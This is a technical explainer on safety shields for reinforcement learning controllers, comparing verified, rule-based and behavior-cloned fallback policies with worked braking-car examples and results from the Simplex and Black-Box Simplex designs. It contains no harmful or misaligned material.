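# Safety shields whose fallback policy is cloned from experts

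## How a shield replaces an action, and where the substitute comes from

A safety shield is a software component that checks every action a learning agent proposes and substitutes another when the proposal fails the check. Engineers mostly add shields to agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which the agent tries actions and gradually learns to prefer those that earn rewards. This trial and error is risky when the agent controls a car or a robot arm. Penalizing unsafe actions during training helps, but according to the overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it does not guarantee that the trained agent will never choose one. A shielded agent can still propose dangerous actions, but the shield replaces them before they reach the motors.

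A policy is any rule that maps the current state to an action. The supervised agent is the *task policy*, which proposes actions to complete its task. The shield has a *monitor*, which decides when to intervene, and a *fallback policy*, which supplies the substitute action. A *takeover* is a run of consecutive steps with the fallback policy in control. Other authors call the fallback a "backup policy", "recovery policy" or "failsafe controller", and control engineers tend to call the whole shield a "safety filter". Some papers, such as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), count the rule that swaps one action for the other as a third component.

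### One step, with a braking car

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s² at most. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, so 20²/(2×8) = 25 m, and the stop takes 2.5 seconds. The shield must intervene before the car is 25 m from the obstacle, because after that point no action can prevent the crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, makes the same point with the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect.

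The monitor tests the proposed action, not just the car's position. Suppose the shield runs ten times a second, and the fallback is a simple rule that brakes at 8 m/s² until the car stops. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 27.3 m from an obstacle, and the task policy, which is rewarded for arriving early, proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor predicts that after one step the car would be 25.29 m from the obstacle and moving at 20.2 m/s. It would then need 25.50 m to stop, so the shield rejects the action and brakes instead. If the task policy had proposed to hold its speed, the car would have ended the step 25.3 m from the obstacle and needed 25 m to stop, so the shield would have allowed the action.

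*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced model predictive shielding, which uses the learned policy if the fallback can still handle the next state, and otherwise uses the fallback. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues write the general form with a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 when the monitor has verified action a in state s, and a replacement function ψ(s). The system executes a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

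A shield rarely replaces just one action. If the task policy keeps proposing the same acceleration, the fallback brakes for three steps, after which the car is slow enough for one step of acceleration to pass the check. That step uses up nearly all the remaining margin, and the next takeover lasts 22 steps and ends with the car almost at rest. Other designs fix the length of a takeover in advance. In *TakeAD* (2025), a method for improving driving networks with data from such interventions, a rule-based expert takes control for two seconds when, for example, it predicts a collision.

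### Masking and projection

Replacement is one of three ways to keep an unsafe action from happening. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues, who call this preemptive shielding, illustrate it with a water tank that holds 100 liters. Once the inflow valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to two liters may enter each second, so their shield removes "open" whenever the level is above 93 liters. *Projection* lets the agent propose an unsafe action, then executes the nearest safe action instead.

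When the car has 27.3 m to go and the agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², replacement brakes at 8 m/s². Projection accelerates at about 1.17 m/s², the largest value that passes the check. This brings the car to the edge of what is safe, so it must brake almost fully in the next step. Masking lets the agent choose any acceleration up to 1.17 m/s².

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three methods stayed safe, and replacement gave the best results on average over five learning algorithms. Replacement also needs a simpler monitor, which only has to test the proposed action and have a substitute ready. Masking needs a description of the whole set of safe actions, and projection needs a search of that set for the action nearest the proposed one. When there is too little time to compute the safe set, Krasowski and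 colleagues consider a ready-made failsafe controller the only feasible choice.

A shield can depend on a fallback it never executes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a projection method that uses a backup maneuver only to determine which states are safe, then applies the nearest admissible action. If the car could not perform the maneuver, the actions the method treats as safe would be unsafe.

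### The recoverable set

The monitor in the example accepted all combinations of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/16. These form the *recoverable set* of the braking rule, the states from which that fallback keeps the system safe from then on. Kim and colleagues define this set in a form that a computer can check. A state belongs to the set if the fallback, started there, avoids every unsafe state for a time T and at time T is in a terminal region that it will never leave. For the car, the terminal region consists of the states in which it is stopped short of the obstacle. Because the fallback keeps a stopped car stopped, checking a few seconds is enough to establish safety for all later time.

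A recoverable set depends on the fallback. With a gentler rule that brakes at 5 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows to 40 m. A car 30 m from the obstacle is therefore inside the first rule's recoverable set but outside the second's. It would stop with 5 m to spare under the hard-braking rule but hit the obstacle at 10 m/s under the gentle one. A shield whose monitor was designed for the first rule but whose fallback follows the second would let the car continue at 30 m and then fail to stop it, even though each part works as designed.

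Early shields could not have this mismatch because a single computation produced both the monitor and the substitute action. Alshiekh and colleagues modeled the environment as a finite game, solved it for the states from which the agent can always avoid harm, and had the shield choose an action leading to another such state. If the agent ranks its preferred actions, the shield takes the first safe one. This works as long as a solver can enumerate the states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the limit of current methods at billions of states, but a robot arm with a camera has more configurations than that. For larger systems, designers usually start with a fallback policy and determine which states it can recover from.

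### Behavior cloning

One way to get such a policy is to copy somebody who already knows how to act. *Behavior cloning* is supervised learning of a map from states to actions using recorded expert behavior. The data are N pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), each made of a state the expert was in and the action the expert took there; for a driver, perhaps a camera image with the current speed, and the positions of the wheel and pedals. A neural network π with adjustable weights θ takes in a state and puts out an action. Training looks for the weights that minimize

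L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²,

the average squared difference between the network's action and the expert's. No term in this loss stands for a collision. The network does not drive during training, either, so it never finds out where its own actions would have led.

To test the trained network, developers compute the same average on pairs they held back. A low test error means that in situations the expert got into, the network acts on average much as the expert did. The error can be low even if the network fails in a rare emergency. An hour of driving at ten frames a second gives 36,000 pairs, and an emergency stop of 2.5 seconds accounts for 25 of them. If the network does not brake at all during the stop, it is off by 8 m/s² on each of those 25 pairs. If it matches the driver perfectly for the rest of the hour, its mean squared error is still only 25×8²/36,000, or about 0.04, which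 corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 m/s².

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a network's test error predicts its driving. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, on recordings of an automated expert, and then had each network attempt a set of trips. Among the half of the networks with the lower error, the correlation between squared error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar accuracy, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. Part of the reason is that random jitter makes a car weave slightly around the right path, while a small but steady pull to one side eventually takes it off the road. The correlation rose to 0.77 in magnitude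 when the test images included views from side-facing cameras, which resemble what a car sees after it has strayed. The expert controlled the throttle and brake in these experiments, so the figures concern only steering, though there is little reason to expect test error to predict braking any better.

Much larger networks have not closed this gap. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a production driver-assistance model and tested many training variants in street scenes reconstructed from real recordings. In one group of variants, the one with extended offline imitation had the lowest error against recorded human paths. It also added more at-fault collisions and road departures than any other variant in the group, though its overall score did not differ by more than the noise.

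A fallback learned by reinforcement learning is also a neural network and may look the same as a clone from outside, but its training has a different goal. The recovery policy in *Recovery RL* (2020) learns to minimize an estimate of the risk of future violations, whereas a clone learns to imitate its experts. Designers can also choose the states in which a recovery policy trains. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained one for a walking robot by starting each episode from randomized joint angles and body heights, including near-falls. A clone's training data covers only the states its experts visited, unless someone deliberately drives the experts into trouble. However, reinforcement learning near the edge of failure means failing often, which matters little in a simulator but is expensive with real hardware.

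### Three sources of a fallback

The most demanding source is a *verified controller*, which has been proved, for a stated model of the system, to keep the system safe starting from any state in a stated set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses this kind of controller as its shield's backup. It first establishes a region that the system never leaves under the backup's control. The shield then lets the task policy act only where the backup can, with high probability, return the system to that region within a set number of steps.

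A *rule-based controller* is a hand-written procedure, with or without a proof. The base shield in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tracks how much room would remain if the car began braking now. When that distance falls below a threshold, the shield blends a braking command into the driving network's proposed action. Developers may use a rule for braking even when they let a network steer. In Lao Siji, a hand-written layer limits the car's speed when it is behind another vehicle, using the network's estimate of where that vehicle is. When Gao and colleagues removed the limit, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 of 433 test scenes. They did not test whether the network could have learned to brake by itself.

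The third source is a *cloned fallback*, a policy obtained wholly or mainly by behavior cloning. It is most appealing when nobody can write a rule for the right response. Stopping is sensible when a robot meets a stationary obstacle, but a robot that has jammed a USB plug into a socket at an angle needs to back out in the right direction, which is hard to specify in general. A person can demonstrate it by remote control. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) collected such demonstrations for this task, each leading from a near-failure back to a safer state, and trained a recovery policy on them before the robot began to learn the task itself. Their method is a hybrid that combines a cloning term, which keeps the policy close to the demonstrated corrections, with a reward for low predicted risk. They acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee.

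The classic shield's guarantee does not depend on a particular kind of fallback. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that in its version of the theorem the fallback can be arbitrary, provided that the monitor accurately predicts whether it will succeed. For the braking rule, the monitor can make that prediction by computing the stopping distance, v²/16. There is no such formula for a clone, because how hard and how early it brakes depends on the current state and on weights learned from drivers who may seldom have had to stop in 25 m. It is therefore unclear how much of the guarantee remains when a clone does the braking.

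## The view that the fallback must be verified in advance

One view, with a long history in control engineering, is that the shield's safety guarantee does not hold until somebody has worked out from which states the clone can stop the car. The best-known form of this view is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a complex, unverifiable controller with a simple, verified one.

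### The Simplex architecture

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, BubbleSort, always sorts correctly, and also have a fast program that is too complicated to verify. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it reorder items but never add, change or delete one. The wrapper then checks that the output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the output is wrong or late, BubbleSort sorts the items instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

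Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still stabilize the system from that state, the command goes through, even if it is wrong. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Their version hands control back when it is safe to do so.

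Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. This example fits the strict view a little awkwardly, because Sha defends the 747 laws as simple, well understood and used by airlines for over 25 years, not as proven safe. Still, a newly trained clone has neither a service record nor a proof.

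The main attraction of the approach is that only the small component needs a proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. Testing alone would be a poor substitute in aviation, where the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes elaborate new methods for testing and specifying AI-controlled machines, but the layer that acts during operation is still a Simplex architecture with a verified safe controller.

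### The proof, and the step that needs the fallback

Let f(s, a) be the state that follows s when the system executes action a, and let β(s) be the fallback's action in s. The proof needs a set of states R with two properties:

1. No state in R is unsafe.
2. If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The recoverable set is the largest set with both properties, but the proof also works for any smaller set that has them. The shield executes the task policy's action a if f(s, a) is in R, and otherwise executes β(s). The claim is that a system starting in R never reaches an unsafe state.

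The proof is by induction on time steps. The initial state is in R by assumption. Now suppose the state at step t is in R.

- **Case A: the task policy's action passes the check.** The monitor has just established that the next state is in R.
- **Case B: the action fails the check.** The fallback acts, so the next state is f(s, β(s)). This is in R *by property 2*.

Either way the next state is in R, so every later state is in R, and by property 1 none of them is unsafe.

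The argument assumes nothing about the task policy, so it covers any learned agent, however bad. But Case B depends entirely on a fact about the fallback. The monitor's verdict doesn't help there, because it shows only that the proposed action was unacceptable.

Suppose a clone does the braking in case B. It brakes at 8 m/s², like the rule, except that it eases off to 6 m/s² while the car slows from 12 to 10 m/s, which takes a third of a second. From 20 m/s the clone now needs 25.9 m to stop instead of 25 m. If the monitor still uses the formula v²/16 and hands over at exactly 25 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s. This can happen even if the monitor measures the car's position and speed perfectly and predicts the effect of every proposed action without error, because Property 2 is false and better measurements or predictions would not make it true.

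This clone has a recoverable set, which at 20 m/s begins 25.9 m from the obstacle. A monitor that used the right boundary would keep the car safe, but to find that boundary the designer has to discover the lapse and establish that there are no others. The theorem in *Human-AI Safety* does not avoid this work, because it requires an accurate monitor, and building one requires knowing R.

Some papers on shields take the fallback as given, which can make this step look easier than it is. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) proves in a few lines that its shield never violates its constraints. The proof assumes a safety controller with property 2, and the paper treats the design of that controller as outside its scope.

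### Model predictive shielding proves less in advance

Osbert Bastani introduced model predictive shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, using a two-stage fallback in which only the second stage needs an advance proof. A recovery policy first tries to bring the robot to a safe resting state, and an equilibrium policy then holds it there. For a running robot, the first would bring it to a halt and the second would keep it standing. Only the equilibrium policy needs a region in which it is proved safe.

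The shield checks the recovery policy by simulation. At each step, it computes the state that the task policy's action would lead to, then simulates up to N steps of the fallback from there. It allows the action only if the simulated path reaches the proved region without entering an unsafe state. Property 2 follows because if the path from the current state reaches the proved region in k steps, the path from the next state reaches it in k − 1, and inside the region the equilibrium policy preserves the property.

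Bastani allows any recovery policy, including a network trained by reinforcement learning, so a clone could fill that role. This relaxes the requirement that everything be proved in advance, and Black-Box Simplex, a later design, relaxes it further. However, Bastani's approach depends on an accurate simulator, and it assumes known, deterministic dynamics and correct perception of obstacles.

Bastani's experiment used a cart that had to travel to the right while keeping a pole on top of it within 0.15 radians of vertical. With only the equilibrium policy as fallback, the cart stayed safe but barely moved, because it could not leave the region proved safe. Adding a learned recovery policy let it travel much further, still without a violation. Bastani then ran the cart for 1,000 steps, although both learned policies had trained on runs of 200. Under the unshielded task policy, the cart was now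 almost never in a safe state, while the shielded cart remained safe throughout. The theorem did not strictly cover this experiment, because the method for proving the region safe requires polynomial dynamics and Bastani only approximated the cart's motion by a polynomial of degree five.

### How designers establish the property

For systems that operate near a resting point, the usual choice is linear feedback, which pushes back in proportion to how far the system has strayed. Hobbs and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A cart has position x₁ and velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1, and the controller applies the acceleration −x₁ − x₂. Take the function

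V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

The derivative of V along the cart's motion is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive, so V never increases. A cart that starts with V ≤ 1 therefore keeps V ≤ 1, and since the ellipse V ≤ 1 lies inside the permitted square, the cart stays safe. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square. Hobbs and colleagues note that it is smaller than the largest region they could have proved safe for this controller, a common limitation of this kind of proof.

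For the pole and cart, Bastani used a computer to search for the largest such region. The program has to show that certain polynomials are never negative, which it does by writing them as sums of squares. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), searching for a barrier function, whose sign marks the edge of a safe region, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

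If the system has a finite model, a program can examine every state. In their water tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the tank's possible behavior with the rules for its valve to produce a game with 602 states. A solver discards the states in which the environment could force a failure, then repeatedly discards those from which it could force the game into a discarded state, until there are no more to discard. In each remaining state, the fallback is an action that keeps the game within the remaining states whatever the environment does, so property 2 holds by construction. The model has to allow for everything the real tank might do. If the inlet can deliver three liters per second and the model allows for at most two, the proof doesn't apply to the real tank.

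A third method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, scores every state by the worst moment that would follow if the fallback took over there. Let h(s) be a number that is positive exactly when s is unsafe. The score is then

V(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t),

where s₀ = s and the fallback chooses every action. The states with V(s) ≤ 0 form the recoverable set. For the braking car, with h equal to minus the distance to the obstacle, the formula gives V = v²/16 − d, which is the boundary the monitor has used all along. Most systems have no such formula, and the traditional approach computes V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion.

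### Could a clone itself be verified?

A cloned fallback could certainly be verified in advance on a small finite model. If a clone acted on the tank's 602 states, a program could look up its action in each one and discard the states from which it might eventually fail. The remaining states would be the clone's recoverable set, which might be small or empty.

For continuous systems, the most relevant work replaces the grid with a second neural network that estimates V. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) require only that the set where the estimate is at most zero has properties 1 and 2 for a given policy, so the estimate need not be accurate. A solver can check these properties if all the functions involved are piecewise linear. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, because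 each unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The solver represents each unit by a yes-or-no variable and searches the whole state space for a counterexample. If there is none, this proves that the set is safe.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) presents a considerably faster method. Both methods repeatedly search for states that violate the two properties, retrain the estimate on them, and call the exact solver once the search finds no more. The older search finds isolated violations close to where it starts. Clement and colleagues instead use an ensemble of decision trees to map whole regions of violations, then draw many training examples from each. For their largest system, a robot arm with six state variables, this raised the certified share of truly safe states from 49% to 70% and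 cut the average time from 133 minutes to 29. Across all five systems, which had two to six state variables, the certified share ranged from 45% for a pole on a cart to 97% for a pendulum.

They also used one certificate to shield a small racing car. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the car crashed every time under the main controller and four times under the backup controller alone, but never with the shield. A fallback that is unreliable by itself can evidently be useful if the shield switches to it in the right states. But the proof does not fully explain this result, because the verified model assumes a free corridor of constant width, which a track with obstacles does not have, and the car braked by a separate rule whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified set.

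The backup in all this was a saturated linear controller, meaning linear feedback u cut off at the limits ±m of what the motors can do. It fits the method well because two ReLU units express the cutoff exactly:

−m + ReLU(u + m) − ReLU(u − m).

A clone made of ReLU units is also piecewise linear, so in principle it could replace the controller. It would probably have far more pieces, and Yang and colleagues found that the number of pieces strongly affects how long the solver takes. Before their improvements, verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take over two hours.

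A harder problem is that the solver examines only an approximation of the combined motion of the system and its backup. Clement and colleagues represent this motion with a ReLU network, and their theorem assumes that the network is exact throughout the certified set. The induction uses this assumption in case B, the same step that relies on the fallback's own property. They suggest adding a safety margin to absorb any error. For a clone, the margin would have to cover the largest error anywhere in the set, and an approximation fitted to sampled states could easily smooth over a lapse as short as the one in the braking example. Writing the clone's own network into the problem would avoid this, leaving only the physics to approximate, but it would make the problem larger.

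A cloned fallback may also have no safe region to certify. Engineers design a linear controller to pull the system back towards a resting point, so some safe region around that point normally exists. Behavior cloning does not ensure this, and the procedure that trains the certificate leaves the policy unchanged. Yang and colleagues saw certified regions shrink during training and sometimes vanish. If that happened with a clone, its designer would not know whether the clone was unsafe or the procedure had failed to find its safe region. The counterexamples might show where to collect more demonstrations, but a retrained clone would need a new proof.

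Clones that work from camera images are much harder to verify. Even a 100-by-100 grayscale image has 10,000 inputs, compared with six variables for the robot arm, and the solver would also need a model of how each action changes the next image. Zheng and colleagues describe severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large neural models directly, so they verify a separate controller instead. Verification is therefore most realistic for a small clone that controls a system with a few measured variables, for which an engineer could often have designed a linear controller instead.

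## The view that each fallback plan can be checked at runtime

On this second view, the fallback policy may be unverified, and even wrong, as long as the shield checks every plan it produces before relying on it. A designer may not know from which states a cloned policy will stop the car, but can still simulate the stop it would make from the current state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, develops this idea in full. Its design treats both the task policy and the fallback as black boxes, so the monitor examines only the commands they output.

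Bastani's model predictive shielding also tests the fallback by simulation. But after a rejection it runs the fallback again, and its proof holds only if the fallback repeats what it did in the simulation. Black-Box Simplex instead stores the commands that passed the check and replays them, so the stored plan doesn't change if the fallback behaves randomly or crashes halfway through an emergency.

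### Black-Box Simplex step by step

The shield always holds one stored plan, which is a finite sequence of commands. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The fallback policy builds a candidate plan that starts with this action and continues with the commands it would use to reach safety afterwards.
3. The monitor predicts what would happen if the system carried out the whole candidate. For a deterministic system it runs a simulation. If there are disturbances, it computes the set of all states the system could reach.
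4. If the candidate passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes it. When only one command is left, the system keeps repeating it.

One clone eases off the brake between 12 and 10 m/s, so it needs 25.9 m to stop from 20 m/s. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30.5 m from the obstacle, and the task policy keeps proposing to hold that speed, which uses up 2 m per step. The first candidate plan is to hold the speed for one step and then brake as the clone would, starting 28.5 m from the obstacle. It passes because the simulated car stops with 2.6 m to spare, and the car holds its speed for that step. The second candidate would start braking at 26.5 m and stop with 0.6 m to spare, so it also passes and the car holds its speed for another step. The third would start braking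 at 24.5 m and hit the obstacle, so the monitor discards it. The car then carries out the rest of the second plan, which is to start braking immediately. It still eases off the brake between 12 and 10 m/s, and it stops 0.6 m short of the obstacle.

Unlike a monitor that relies on the formula v²/16, this one works even if nobody knows about the clone's lapse, because the lapse shows up in the simulation. If the clone never braked at all, every candidate plan would fail, and the car would follow an older plan and stop earlier than necessary.

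### Safety does not depend on the fallback, but performance does

Sheikhi and colleagues call a plan *permanently safe* from a given state if the system stays within its safety limits while carrying out the plan and then repeating the last command forever, under every disturbance the model allows. A monitor is *correct* if it accepts only permanently safe plans. They prove in their safety theorem that if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor is correct, the system never leaves its safety limits, whatever the task policy and the fallback produce.

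The proof is by induction, as for the verified fallback, but it shows at each step that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. After the shield runs the plan's first command, the remaining plan is permanently safe from the next state, and the monitor replaces a plan only with another permanently safe one. When the shield rejects an action, the proof therefore needs only the safety of the stored plan, which the monitor established before storing it.

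A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, and a parked car would stay parked. The transparency theorem therefore gives conditions under which the shield never interferes:

- every action the task policy proposes leads to a state from which some permanently safe plan exists;
- the fallback finds a permanently safe plan starting with the proposed action whenever there is one;
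- the monitor accepts every permanently safe plan.

Only the second condition depends on the quality of the fallback. A bad clone reduces performance, because the shield overrides actions that a better fallback could have followed with a safe plan. Hardly any clone would meet the condition exactly, and the theorem does not estimate how much performance would be lost with a fairly good one. "Safety" also means only staying within the specified limits. If those limits concern only obstacles ahead, a car that stops in a fast lane because its clone found no acceptable plan counts as safe, even with a truck behind it.

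### Fifteen aircraft and an unreliable fallback

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s with a fallback they knew to be imperfect, the ACAS Xu neural networks. These networks imitate a large precomputed table of collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft, and they can lead to collisions when they fly the aircraft step after step. The required separation was 1,500 ft. With three aircraft, the minimum separation was 175 ft with the networks alone and 1,602 ft with runtime checks. When fifteen aircraft crossed a circle with runtime checks, the minimum was 1,500.5 ft, and the aircraft settled into a pattern resembling a roundabout.

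This is good evidence for the safety theorem, since the combined system was safe even though the fallback was plainly unsafe by itself. The result also depends heavily on accurate prediction, because a shield can let aircraft come within half a foot of the limit only if its model is almost exact. Real F-16s in gusty air would need a wider margin.

### Networks that imitate model predictive control

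Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, reached a similar design starting from model predictive control. At every step, this method finds the best sequence of the next N inputs that satisfies the safety limits, then applies only the first. The optimization can be very slow. A standard solver took about 1.6 s for a simulated quadcopter that needed a new command every 0.1 s. Hose and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate the solver, using 9.6 million examples for the quadcopter. This is behavior cloning with the solver as the expert. The network outputs the whole sequence of inputs, so it serves as both task policy and fallback.

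Let x₀ be the current state and x_k the state that the model predicts after k inputs. A sequence (u₀, …, u_{N−1}) passes the online test if the inputs and the states x₀ to x_{N−1} stay within their limits and x_N lies in a *terminal set*. A simple terminal controller K, usually linear feedback, keeps the system in that set forever. After executing u₀, the shield builds its next fallback plan by shifting the sequence:

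(u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, K(x_N)).

The shifted plan visits states the test has already covered, then adds one step inside the terminal set, so it also passes the test from the new state. The system uses the network's latest sequence if that sequence passes the test and its cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. Otherwise, it uses the shifted plan. The cost rule also ensures that the system eventually reaches its target. Only the controller at the end of the plan needs a proof in advance, as in Bastani's design.

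On fresh test states, 72% of the quadcopter network's sequences passed the check. When the network flew the quadcopter unchecked, 84.8% of simulated flights respected all limits. With the check, all flights did, and the shifted plan was used in about 8% of steps. In one flight, the network's sequences were acceptable for the first 0.6 s. The unchecked quadcopter then flew into a wall, while the checked one avoided it by following its shifted plan for three steps. In the second test, on a chemical reactor, the network alone was safe in 99.9% of runs, but the system still used the shifted plan in 49% of steps. It nearly always did so because the shifted plan scored better on the control objective, so frequent rejections do not necessarily mean that a clone is dangerous.

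A successor, *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the stored plan but trains networks directly on predicted costs and violations instead of by imitation. It compares them with imitators on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm reaching into a shelf. The directly trained networks broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without the check and in none with it. The unchecked imitators did about as well on the quadcopter and the chain, but never reached the target with the arm. The arm was standing still in all of its training states, so the imitators had no examples of how to begin a plan while it was moving.

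That study also tested the system without the network. A conventional solver computed one plan at the start of each episode, and the system followed that plan while the terminal controller extended it at each step. This succeeded in every episode on all four systems, at a cost within 1.6% of full model predictive control. On the arm, the cost was slightly lower than with the network. The networks helped when the initial plan was deliberately poor, cutting the excess cost on the arm from 71% to 5%, but safety in all these tests came from the initial plan and the check.

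Other recent designs also store a plan but place stricter requirements on the fallback, and a fully unverified fallback remains unusual. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) describes *gatekeeper* as a method in which the system keeps its committed trajectory until it finds a valid new one. Kim and colleagues explain that gatekeeper also searches for the latest time the backup could take over, whereas model predictive shielding fixes that time in advance. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), which applies the method to urban air traffic, defines the backup controller as one that keeps the system inside a known safe set. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) runs several backup policies in parallel, and its experiments begin by verifying offline that each one is valid under the initial conditions.

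### What the check requires

Under the safety theorem, safety depends on the monitor rather than the fallback, and a correct monitor requires an accurate model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², a monitor that assumes 8 m/s² still stores the same stop from 26.5 m as before, and the car hits the obstacle at 11.6 m/s. The same error makes both the check and the stored plan wrong, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, describes as a shared failure of permission and fallback. The remedy is for the model to include everything that might happen, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend for systems that deviate from their models. But if the monitor allowed for 5 m/s², the car would have to start braking much earlier even on dry roads.

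Measurement errors cause similar trouble because every prediction starts from the measured state. When Clement, Farsang and colleagues added errors of up to a thousandth of a radian to the arm's joint angles, and similarly small errors to its speeds, the success rate of conventional model predictive control fell by 49 percentage points. Their network, run without the check, tolerated errors ten times as large. But the guarantee assumes exact measurements, so it doesn't cover errors of either size.

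Traffic adds drivers whose actions nobody can predict exactly. *REINS* (2026), an AI agent that plans trajectories for a simulated highway car, checks every action by simulating what follows, yet more than 5% of its episodes ended in a collision. Such a check can miss a collision if the simulation predicts another driver's actions wrongly or ends too early. *AutoAgent0* (2026) verifies each recovery trajectory before a car follows it. If none passes, the car brakes, and the braking does not have to pass the same check. Black-Box Simplex would instead use a stored plan that passed an earlier check, but that plan helps only if the check allowed for everything the other drivers might have done since.

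A safe first plan is the easiest requirement to meet, since it concerns one plan from one state, and a car that starts parked can stay parked. Keeping a safe plan becomes harder if the safety limits change during operation. A robot exploring an unknown building may discover that the place where its stored plan ends is occupied. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the shifting argument then works only if successive terminal sets are compatible and new information is consistent with the true surroundings.

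Every plan must also end in a way that stays safe forever. A car can stop, but fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so Sheikhi and colleagues suggest flying a group of them in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes. In their other case study, where robots drive across a circle, a plan passed the check only if the paths ahead of the robots at its end did not cross. A pole balanced on a cart needs constant correction, so Hose and colleagues end their plans with a feedback controller instead of repeating the last command. The ending must be proved safe, but for the quadcopter and the chain of masses, Clement, Farsang and colleagues only tested the terminal set on many sampled states. The theorem therefore applies there only if no state between the samples would fail the test.

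Finally, the computation has to finish in time. The network and the simulation together took 0.21 ms for Hose and colleagues' quadcopter, well within the 0.1 s time step. Computing every state that a disturbed system could reach takes longer. A late result is harmless because the system falls back on the stored plan, but Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit systems where results are often late. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the tradeoff as shifting effort from computing large safe sets offline to planning online from a small one.

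### Why camera-based manipulation rarely qualifies

A robot arm that works from camera images usually meets only the requirement of a safe first plan, since it can start at rest with an empty gripper. The model is the biggest obstacle, because a simulator needs the object's shape, weight and friction to predict whether a grasp will hold, and a camera shows at best its shape. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a plan can pass verification while relying on outdated perception or missing assumptions about contact.

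Simulating the clone itself is also difficult. If it chooses one action at a time from an image, checking a three-second plan at ten steps per second means predicting thirty images and running the clone on each. Some clones avoid this by outputting a sequence of actions at once, but the monitor still has to predict how those actions will affect the objects. Many systems use the policy's internal signals instead of predicting physical outcomes. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, scores based on these signals measure how reliable a behavior appears or how familiar it is to the policy, not whether it succeeds.

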